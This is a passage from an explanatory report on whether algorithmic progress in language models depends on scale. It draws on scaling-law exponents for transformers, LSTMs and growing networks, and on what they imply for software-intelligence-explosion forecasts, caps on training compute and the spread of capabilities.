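Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the network's width, and ℓ is its number of layers. Data and architecture affect the coefficients but not the exponents.

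The training-time term comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Often only a few tokens are plausible, and to give them nearly all the probability, the model has to spread its scores far apart. Let β be the size of that spread. Once β is large, most of the remaining error comes from near-ties between the top tokens, and the share of cases that are still near-ties shrinks as 1/β. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/β and its slope to 1/β². Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope:

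dβ/dτ ∝ β^(−2), so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Progress slows because the training signal weakens faster than the loss. The argument barely depends on what the text is about, as long as the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. It applies only in the middle of training, when β is large but still far below its final value. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this law if it first chose among groups of tokens instead of scoring the whole vocabulary at once.

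The other two terms have simpler explanations. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the resulting interference falls as 1/m. Many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out, and the remaining error falls as 1/ℓ.

The compute law follows in two steps. A transformer has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the width and depth errors add up to the least when

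m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

This ratio is constant, so m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3), and their two errors merge into one that falls as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D. The formula becomes

L = L_0 + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

This is the two-variable law from the first section with p = q = 1/3, so the compute exponent, pq/(p+q), is 1/6 (about 0.167) regardless of the coefficients.

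Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of transformers. They mostly fixed the exponents and fitted only the coefficients, but they also checked what happened when the exponents could vary:

| Models | Predicted exponents | Fitted exponents | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four of eight models | Time 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | Not available |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width 1, depth 1, data 0.33 | 0.87, 0.97, 0.34 | 0.16 |
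| Farseer, 324 runs | Model size 0.33, data 0.33 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.16 |

The last column follows from the fitted exponents. The agreement is good but not perfect. For example, Farseer's model-size exponent is about three standard errors below one third. Liu and Gore also left out ten Chinchilla runs with very little data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, because they considered these models too undertrained for the formula to apply.

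*On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits a separate curve for each model size to nearly the same Chinchilla runs. The resulting data exponents mostly range from 0.3 to 0.6, which doesn't look like a universal one third. Yet a flexible fit to the same runs gives a compute exponent of 0.16. For Chinchilla, at least, the evidence for a compute exponent near one sixth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the separate laws behind it.

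The older view may describe an earlier phase of training. Liu and Gore say the start of training matches a theory based on language statistics, which predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. They think the softmax effect takes over later, when the model's predictions become more sharply peaked.

### Networks that grow during training

Chen and colleagues found two changes to the transformer that seem to raise its exponent. They divided the network into a beginning, a middle and an end, and compared eight versions using amounts of compute from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

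The first change makes the network deeper partway through training. Each token passes through the middle section twice at first and four times later. The added passes can use copies of the existing layers that then train separately, or they can keep sharing the same weights. The second change is a "boundary operator" between sections, which rescales the network's internal signal and adds back the output of the first section. It needs almost no extra computation.

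| Version | Gain over a standard transformer at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with separate weights, plus operator | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Growth with shared weights, plus operator | About 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers from the start, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the fitted exponent was 0.1168 for growth with separate weights and 0.1113 for the standard transformer. On a more educational selection, the exponents were 0.1146 and 0.1095. The ratio is about 1.05 in both cases, so the gain over the standard transformer should grow by 11–12% with every tenfold increase in compute. That is far less than in the MIT fits, where the same increase multiplies the transformer's gain over the LSTM by 2.4.

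Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to how much of its depth a network uses. In a standard transformer, the internal signal gets larger from layer to layer, so each later layer changes it proportionally less. Well-balanced models get deeper as budgets grow, so this waste would grow too. The operator keeps the later layers useful. Growing the network during training saves compute differently, by not running the extra layers while the network is still learning simple patterns.

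One of their checks supports this explanation. When they held depth at 11 layers and increased only the width, the operator's gain no longer grew with compute. Muon's advantage over Adam also depended on depth. It stayed constant when only width increased but shrank when depth increased too.

They then trained a much larger model with growth and separate weights. It ended with 7.4 billion parameters and used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times as much as the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. Based on the fitted laws, its advantage over a standard transformer is 1.8-fold at that budget and is projected to be 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP.

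The test is less decisive than it looks because the team didn't train a standard transformer with the same budget, so it checked only one curve and couldn't measure the gap between the two. Judging by the losses and exponents in the paper, the reducible loss at this scale is probably around 0.75. A 1.8-fold advantage would then lower the loss by only about 0.05, so a forecast error of 0.03 is large by comparison. A standard transformer might also have beaten its own forecast.

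The large model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. Growth and the operator account for only about a 1.8-fold reduction, so most of the difference must come from better data and other improvements since 2020.

Two results indicate that the data alone do not always fix the exponent. In theoretical work, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan compared networks that adapt their internal features during training with networks that keep nearly the same features and only learn how to combine them. According to Wang's summary, adapting the features raises the exponents for training time and compute on hard tasks, which the initial features represent poorly, but makes little difference on easy ones. Wang also describes an experiment on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, in which convolutional networks improved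 faster with scale than transformers because the convolutional design matched that structure. Neither result shows how LSTMs compare with transformers on real text.

### Could the steeper slope be an illusion?

Chen and colleagues measured a tiny difference between the exponents, 0.1168 and 0.1113. When compute grows 100-fold, this difference changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by 2.6%, or about 0.025 in loss at 10^20 FLOP.

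A better coefficient alone can't explain the rising gains, because the gain would then stay constant, as it did for the version with more layers and no operator. Chen and colleagues found the gains by interpolating between measured losses, so the rise doesn't depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss.

The exponents depend on the estimated loss floor, which the team fitted for the standard transformer and used for every version. As in the MIT experiment, an error in a shared floor moves both exponents together. Such an error could explain the whole difference between the exponents of two designs with such similar losses only if the floor were too high by about half of the reducible loss, which is hard to believe.

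Separate floors are a bigger problem. If growth lowered the floor by just 5% of the reducible loss, or about 0.06, two designs with the same exponent would appear to have different exponents over this range. The gain would still depend on scale, but it wouldn't follow a power law, and the estimate of a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP would be too low.

Poor tuning could produce an error in either direction. When Chen and colleagues trained the operator version with settings chosen for the standard transformer, its loss rose by only 0.008 in an eight-layer model, but its exponent advantage disappeared. When they kept each design's settings the same at every size, the advantage of growth looked larger than it was. This hurt the standard transformer most, because its best learning rate falls fastest as the model grows.

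They therefore tuned each design separately, first at a small size and then with a rule for lowering the learning rate in larger models. This is much more careful than most comparisons of architectures. But they fitted the learning-rate rule on models with 8 to 10 layers and applied it to models with up to 20, and they used the same batch size for every run. If these choices raised the largest standard transformer's loss by 0.025 without affecting the smaller ones or the other designs, they would account for the entire difference in exponents.

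The rising gain between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP is probably real, since it appears in several versions and on two datasets, and disappears when depth stays fixed. A permanent change in the exponent is harder to establish. The MIT team's difference between LSTMs and transformers is almost five times as large, so only a larger error could produce it. But that team tuned less thoroughly and fitted the LSTM over only a tenfold range of compute.

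### Do the two cases conflict?

Liu and Gore expect architectural changes, such as passing a token through the same layers repeatedly, to affect only the coefficients, particularly the one for depth. Lowering the depth coefficient in their formula gives a constant gain, but Chen and colleagues measured a growing one. Liu and Gore's prediction applies only if the change leaves the underlying mechanisms alone, and the boundary operator may not meet that condition if it changes how much later layers contribute.

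The evidence conflicts less than the predictions do. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary, the implied compute exponent came out about 4% below one sixth, and they reasonably counted the fits as agreeing with that value. Growth and the operator together raised the exponent by only 5%, and Liu and Gore's fits are too loose to rule out a change that small.

The experiments may also cover different stages of training. Chen and colleagues' standard transformer has an exponent of 0.111, well below one sixth. They trained it on about 5 tokens per parameter, while Liu and Gore's fits give a best ratio of about 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer. Liu and Gore's formula may not apply to models trained on so little text for their size. If all transformers approach the same exponent with more training, the gain from growth would eventually stop increasing, and the projection for 10^25 FLOP would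 be too high.

### Are LSTMs in the same class?

Liu and Gore base their argument on current language models and don't say whether it covers LSTMs. An LSTM language model meets the main conditions for the training-time law because it also uses softmax to choose the next token and has to learn the same peaked probabilities.

It lacks attention, however, which may be where training slows down. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) examined Pythia models. Late in training, the scores in some attention layers kept growing at about the predicted rate, while those in the output layer had stopped growing. The team then trained a small transformer to copy another model's raw scores, which removed the output softmax from the training loss. The loss still followed a one-third law.

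This doesn't exclude LSTMs from the class. The same team found in simplified models that a softmax anywhere in the network produces the one-third law if it has to learn peaked probabilities, and an LSTM has a softmax at its output. Its gates might cause the same slowdown, since the function that controls them is mathematically a softmax with two options. The training-time law therefore gives no reason to expect a lower exponent for LSTMs.

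The depth law fits LSTMs less well, because it describes the many similar layers of a transformer. It probably doesn't describe the LSTM in the MIT experiment at all, since adding a second layer made that model worse. If the law did apply, the LSTM would have a higher floor rather than a lower exponent, because it had one layer at every size and its depth error would therefore stay the same.

An LSTM also forgets earlier text, which adds an error that the formula doesn't include. When several errors each fall as a power law, the one that falls most slowly eventually dominates. If an LSTM's memory improves only slowly as the network grows, forgetting could give it a lower exponent than a transformer even if its other errors obey the universal laws. In Wang's calculation, the same weakness would lower ρ if rarer patterns tend to depend on more distant text.

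There is little direct evidence on whether architecture can change the exponent. Chen and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't report an exponent for LSTMs. In the MIT experiment, even the transformer's exponent was only 0.093, so those models may be too small for the one-sixth law to apply. The nearly equal exponents of xLSTM and transformers suggest that a recurrent network can have about the same exponent as a transformer if its memory is good enough. Older LSTMs may still have a lower exponent. In that case, the switch to transformers could have raised the exponent even if most later changes to the transformer have only improved the coefficients.

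## What follows for forecasts and for limits on training compute?

Suppose effective compute has grown 12-fold a year and physical compute 4-fold. One forecaster uses the multiplicative model and attributes the remaining factor of 3 to steady software progress. Another attributes it to a single past switch to a method with a scaling exponent 1.79 times as high, since 4^1.79 = 12.

If physical compute stops growing, the first forecaster still expects effective compute to grow 3^5 = 243-fold in five years. The second expects no increase unless researchers discover something new. If physical compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, it rises 1,024-fold in five years, and both forecasters expect effective compute to rise about 250,000-fold.

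The truth could easily lie between the two. In the MIT fits, the transformer's exponent is about 1.39 times the LSTM's. If compute grows 4-fold a year, that ratio would account for a 1.7-fold yearly gain and leave 1.75-fold for other improvements. The "mixed" column below assumes this split and lets the other improvements continue at the same rate regardless of how compute changes.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Multiplicative model | Mixed | Higher exponent, no new discoveries |
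|---|---|---|---|
| none | 243 | 17 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 7,800 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 4-fold | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 8-fold | 8 million | 31 million | 124 million |

The numbers are the factors by which effective compute grows in five years. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a constant multiplier will predict too little progress if compute growth speeds up and too much if it slows down.

All these figures use the old algorithm as the reference, so converting them into predictions of loss requires the old algorithm's scaling law. Combining them with the new algorithm's exponent would count the steeper slope twice.

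Gundlach and colleagues conclude that shortages of energy or chips, or legal limits on compute, could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware progress. They think the current growth in AI capabilities may therefore be more brittle than forecasters commonly assume. This follows if future gains depend on scale as much as the transformer's did. Past gains alone can't establish that, because the next important inventions could help equally at every compute budget.

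### What r measures

The disagreement matters most for forecasts in which hardware stays fixed and software improves very quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what could happen once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI, and this loop could run on existing chips. Diminishing returns would slow the loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

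Models of this process usually describe the returns to research with a parameter called r. Software efficiency A is proportional to R^r, where R is the total research effort so far, so doubling R multiplies A by 2^r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R then grows at a speed proportional to A:

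dR/dt ∝ A ∝ R^r

Dividing by R shows that the percentage growth rate of R is proportional to R^(r−1). If r is above 1, growth gets faster as research accumulates, which is the software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, growth slows. The result depends on a shortcut, because r usually comes from estimates of training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently the finished models operate.

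The usual way to estimate r, as Davidson describes it, is

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)/(growth rate of research inputs)

Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that efficiency has probably grown faster than that number, which puts r above 1.

An invented example shows how much a changing exponent could matter. If research inputs double every year and efficiency triples, efficiency doubles 1.58 times for each doubling of inputs, so r = 1.58. If efficiency would have grown only 1.75-fold a year without growth in compute, as in the mixed forecast, r falls to 0.81, and the same history points to a slowdown instead of an explosion.

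### Ho's objection

In Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of software progress, Ho, first author on the historical study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objects that existing models attribute software progress either to research effort alone or to research effort and the compute used for experiments. Ho knows of none that explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. If larger runs do contribute, the models attribute to researchers gains that came from scaling up what they had already found.

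Davidson illustrates the problem with a hypothetical mixture-of-experts design. Researchers discover it when the largest training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and developers then scale up to 10^25 FLOP, where it gives a 4-fold gain. Using 4 to calculate r would be a mistake, because most of that gain would not have appeared if the compute budget had stayed constant.

Ho also thinks many estimates of r are too low because they assume that software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, whereas Ho's best guess is 10-fold. By the formula above, that change alone would roughly double r. But the two corrections overlap. If steeper scaling partly explains why measured progress has been so fast, the full 10-fold rate can't hold if compute is fixed.

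Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, but still possible, and puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in one year at roughly 15%. AI systems doing research might find methods that save a great deal of compute at existing budgets, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Ho suspects that either would be hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have done so already.

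Better data could also avoid the bottleneck. Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practise, could drive an explosion on their own. The objection is therefore strongest for network architectures and weakest for data, which may account for most of the recent progress.

### Davidson's two measurements

In November 2026, Davidson accepted that scale-dependent algorithms inflate r but argued that the effect is probably small. The size of the bias depends on which algorithm is the reference and how much compute has grown since. A comparison between today's transformers and LSTMs includes many years of compute growth. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's algorithms, so only one year of growth can distort the result.

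Davidson's invented company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company can measure the year's algorithmic progress in two ways:

| | 2026 algorithms at the 2026 budget | 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the 2026 algorithms use | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match them | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
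| Efficiency gain | about 3 | 2.5 |

The first measurement is the natural one, because the company has already trained the 2026 model. The second requires an extra training run at the old budget, but it is closer to a software intelligence explosion, in which a new algorithm gets no more compute than the one it replaces.

Even this small difference could decide the argument when r is close to 1. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, replacing the first gain, 3.3 before rounding, with 2.5 lowers r by 24%. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, still above the threshold, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. According to Ho, published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

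The size of the bias depends on how steeply recent algorithms scale compared with those of the year before. In Davidson's example, tripling compute increases the gain by a third, and the second measurement gives 2.5. If the gain grew as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, that measurement would give 2.2. If it grew as slowly as the advantage of Chen and colleagues' growing networks, the measurement would give about 3.2, and the bias would hardly matter. A switch as important as the one from LSTMs to transformers doesn't happen every year, so the smaller correction seems more typical.

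Davidson's argument defends estimates that companies make in this way. It is a weaker defense of published values of r based on the historical trend, because that trend comes from a regression on data from more than a decade, during which compute grew.

Even the second measurement doesn't fully reproduce a world with fixed compute. It holds the final training run constant, but the experiments that led to the new algorithms may have grown during the year, so the 2.5-fold gain may be higher than fixed compute would have allowed. The figure could also be too low, because the company chose its 2026 algorithms for how well they worked at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who knew they would have only 10^25 FLOP might have chosen different ones and gained more.

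Fixed hardware also doesn't fix the amount of compute in each training run. Eth and Davidson say the months needed to train each new generation of AI could be a bottleneck, and suggest that developers could use more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs. But a run that takes one week instead of three months on the same chips uses about one-thirteenth of the compute. If the gain in Davidson's example follows a power law, it falls from 2.5 at 10^25 FLOP to about 1.3 in the shorter run. If the gains from new algorithms grow with scale, developers would therefore lose some of the benefit by training more often.

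Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data behind these two measurements, including the scaling curve for the previous year's algorithms and the new algorithms' performance at both budgets. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 contain neither, though Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could use OpenAI's to measure how much faster loss has been falling.

### Could larger budgets reveal better algorithms?

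James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, argues that scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Ho's argument for "less likely" is that if past progress at constant compute was slower than forecasters thought, future progress at constant compute will probably be slower too.

For the opposite case, Tillman imagines algorithms in separate pools that open up as compute grows. An algorithm that needs 10^27 FLOP to show a clear benefit is practically out of reach for researchers limited to 10^23, and as more researchers gain large compute budgets, they explore each pool more thoroughly. In this case, we can learn little from past discoveries about what the next pool contains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that an explosion that begins when training runs use 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody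 could have found with 10^27.

Tillman expects richer pools at larger scale partly for philosophical reasons. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet humans can do many calculations that no other primate can. Good organisation also probably helps 10,000 people more than it helps 10. These comparisons make the idea plausible, but we can't derive a rate of progress from them, and the pools could equally well get smaller.

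The argument also applies mainly to an explosion that starts after compute has grown a lot. If hardware stopped growing tomorrow, the pools that require more than today's compute budgets would stay closed. Automated researchers could still search the open pools more thoroughly than people have, and the newest of these may be largely unexplored if compute has grown too fast for researchers to keep up.

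Automated researchers would also have to find scale-dependent algorithms with limited experiments, a difficulty that Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses. But an algorithm that helps most at large scale can still show promise at small scale. For example, Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformers with about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, enough for 50 million experiments of 10^19 FLOP.

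Researchers with that many experiments could fit a scaling curve to each promising idea and extrapolate. This would work well for an algorithm with a smooth, steep curve but badly for one that is useless below a threshold, as reinforcement learning on reasoning may be. How much fixed hardware slows discovery therefore depends on whether researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones, which is separate from whether the gains are constant.

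A large enough change in the exponent could make fixed hardware less of an obstacle. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden consider what it would take to fit 30 years of AI progress into one year. They think a new paradigm that brings massive progress without a large increase in effective compute is more likely than an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude.

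Davidson illustrates the idea with a paradigm in which every doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. In the changing-exponent model, the new exponent would be about 10 times the old one, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. If researchers then made the new method 100 times more efficient, the gain would be about 20 orders of magnitude measured against the old method, but only two measured against the new one.

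This shows why "effective compute" can become almost meaningless after a change of paradigm, but it requires an exponent ratio far beyond any in the experiments. The MIT team's ratio for transformers and LSTMs was 1.39, and that estimate is uncertain.

### How long would a cap on training runs hold?

Some policy proposals would cap the compute a developer may use in a single training run. Better algorithms weaken such a cap over time because they let developers do more with the permitted compute. Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's text assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year.

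A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 500 times smaller than the largest current pretraining runs. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, then in 5.7 years developers could match today's largest runs without exceeding the cap. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, roughly the rate in the fixed-budget experiments, this would take 13 years.

The proposed agreement would also restrict algorithmic research, a measure described in the proposal as "controversial and normally a bad idea". Tillman argues that such restrictions are less necessary if most past gains needed growing compute, because a cap on training runs would then be more effective on its own. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make new scale-dependent algorithms harder to discover.

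The longer estimate has several weak points. The 1.6-fold rate comes from experiments with about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, far below the cap, and a new scale-dependent algorithm would help more at 10^24 FLOP than in those experiments. Developers who couldn't train larger models would also have a stronger reason to look for methods that suit runs just below the cap. And if the cap covered only individual runs, they could keep increasing their total compute and use it for more experiments.

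Better data could also make a cap on training compute less effective. Patel and Han expect data improvements to help small models more than large ones, so a cap would keep developers at the model sizes where these improvements help most.

Developers could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If developers could achieve the same saving under the cap, the 13 years would shrink to about 6. DistilBERT is a small, early model, and its result may not carry over to current ones. Distillation also requires that someone has already trained the larger model, so it could more easily help developers under a cap match existing systems than surpass them. To close this loophole, a cap would have to count the compute used to train the larger model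 or restrict access to that model.

### Allowing more compute but fewer discoveries

Another kind of proposal would let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. Tillman's example is *AI 2040*, a plan in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Slowing the research would be harder if important algorithms help more at larger scale, because growing compute budgets would make undiscovered ones easier to notice.

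If an undiscovered algorithm had the same exponent advantage over today's methods as the transformer had over the LSTM in the MIT fits, its compute-equivalent gain would grow about 210-fold as compute budgets grew a million-fold. A 1.2-fold gain that a researcher might overlook in a noisy experiment would become a gain of about 250-fold, which would be obvious even in a careless one. Tillman similarly argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible version might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and someone would surely notice.

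This argument assumes that researchers can still try new designs at large scale. A government could restrict large training runs to approved algorithms, and it would need to supervise only the few companies with enough compute for such runs. Small experiments would be much harder to supervise, and they could still reveal an algorithm whose advantage is visible with little compute. So the policy would work best at blocking algorithms that show no benefit until a run is very large.

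### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit on pretraining loss would not require predicting algorithmic progress. A new algorithm that lowers the loss brings a model closer to the limit, whether the gain is constant or grows with scale. In late 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

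Kaplan supports work on shared measures of this kind to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could hold it constant while making the finished model much more capable. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same test text. A company knows the final loss only after training, so it would need a reliable scaling law to predict whether a planned run would cross the limit.

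### Who gains from scale-dependent algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with more compute have benefited more from algorithmic progress. They estimate that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP but 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier.

If one developer has 100 times as much compute as another and both use LSTMs, the larger developer's reducible loss is 27% lower, according to the MIT fits. If both switch to transformers, it is 35% lower. The switch improves both developers' models but widens the gap between them. The smaller developer still needs 100 times its current compute to catch up, but the extra compute now improves its model more.

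This conclusion assumes that both developers have access to the same algorithms. If the larger developer keeps its methods secret, its lead will be even wider. The lead will narrow if a new algorithm helps small runs most, as data filtering does.

Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale also affects how soon smaller developers can reproduce today's most advanced models. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year at every scale, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP falls to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years. If a higher scaling exponent explains all the measured progress and nobody discovers anything new, the compute needed stays at 10^26 FLOP, and only cheaper chips make the model easier to reproduce. Dangerous capabilities would then spread more slowly than we would expect from the historical trend.

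Distillation could still let smaller developers catch up quickly. Ho suggests it may help explain how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute.
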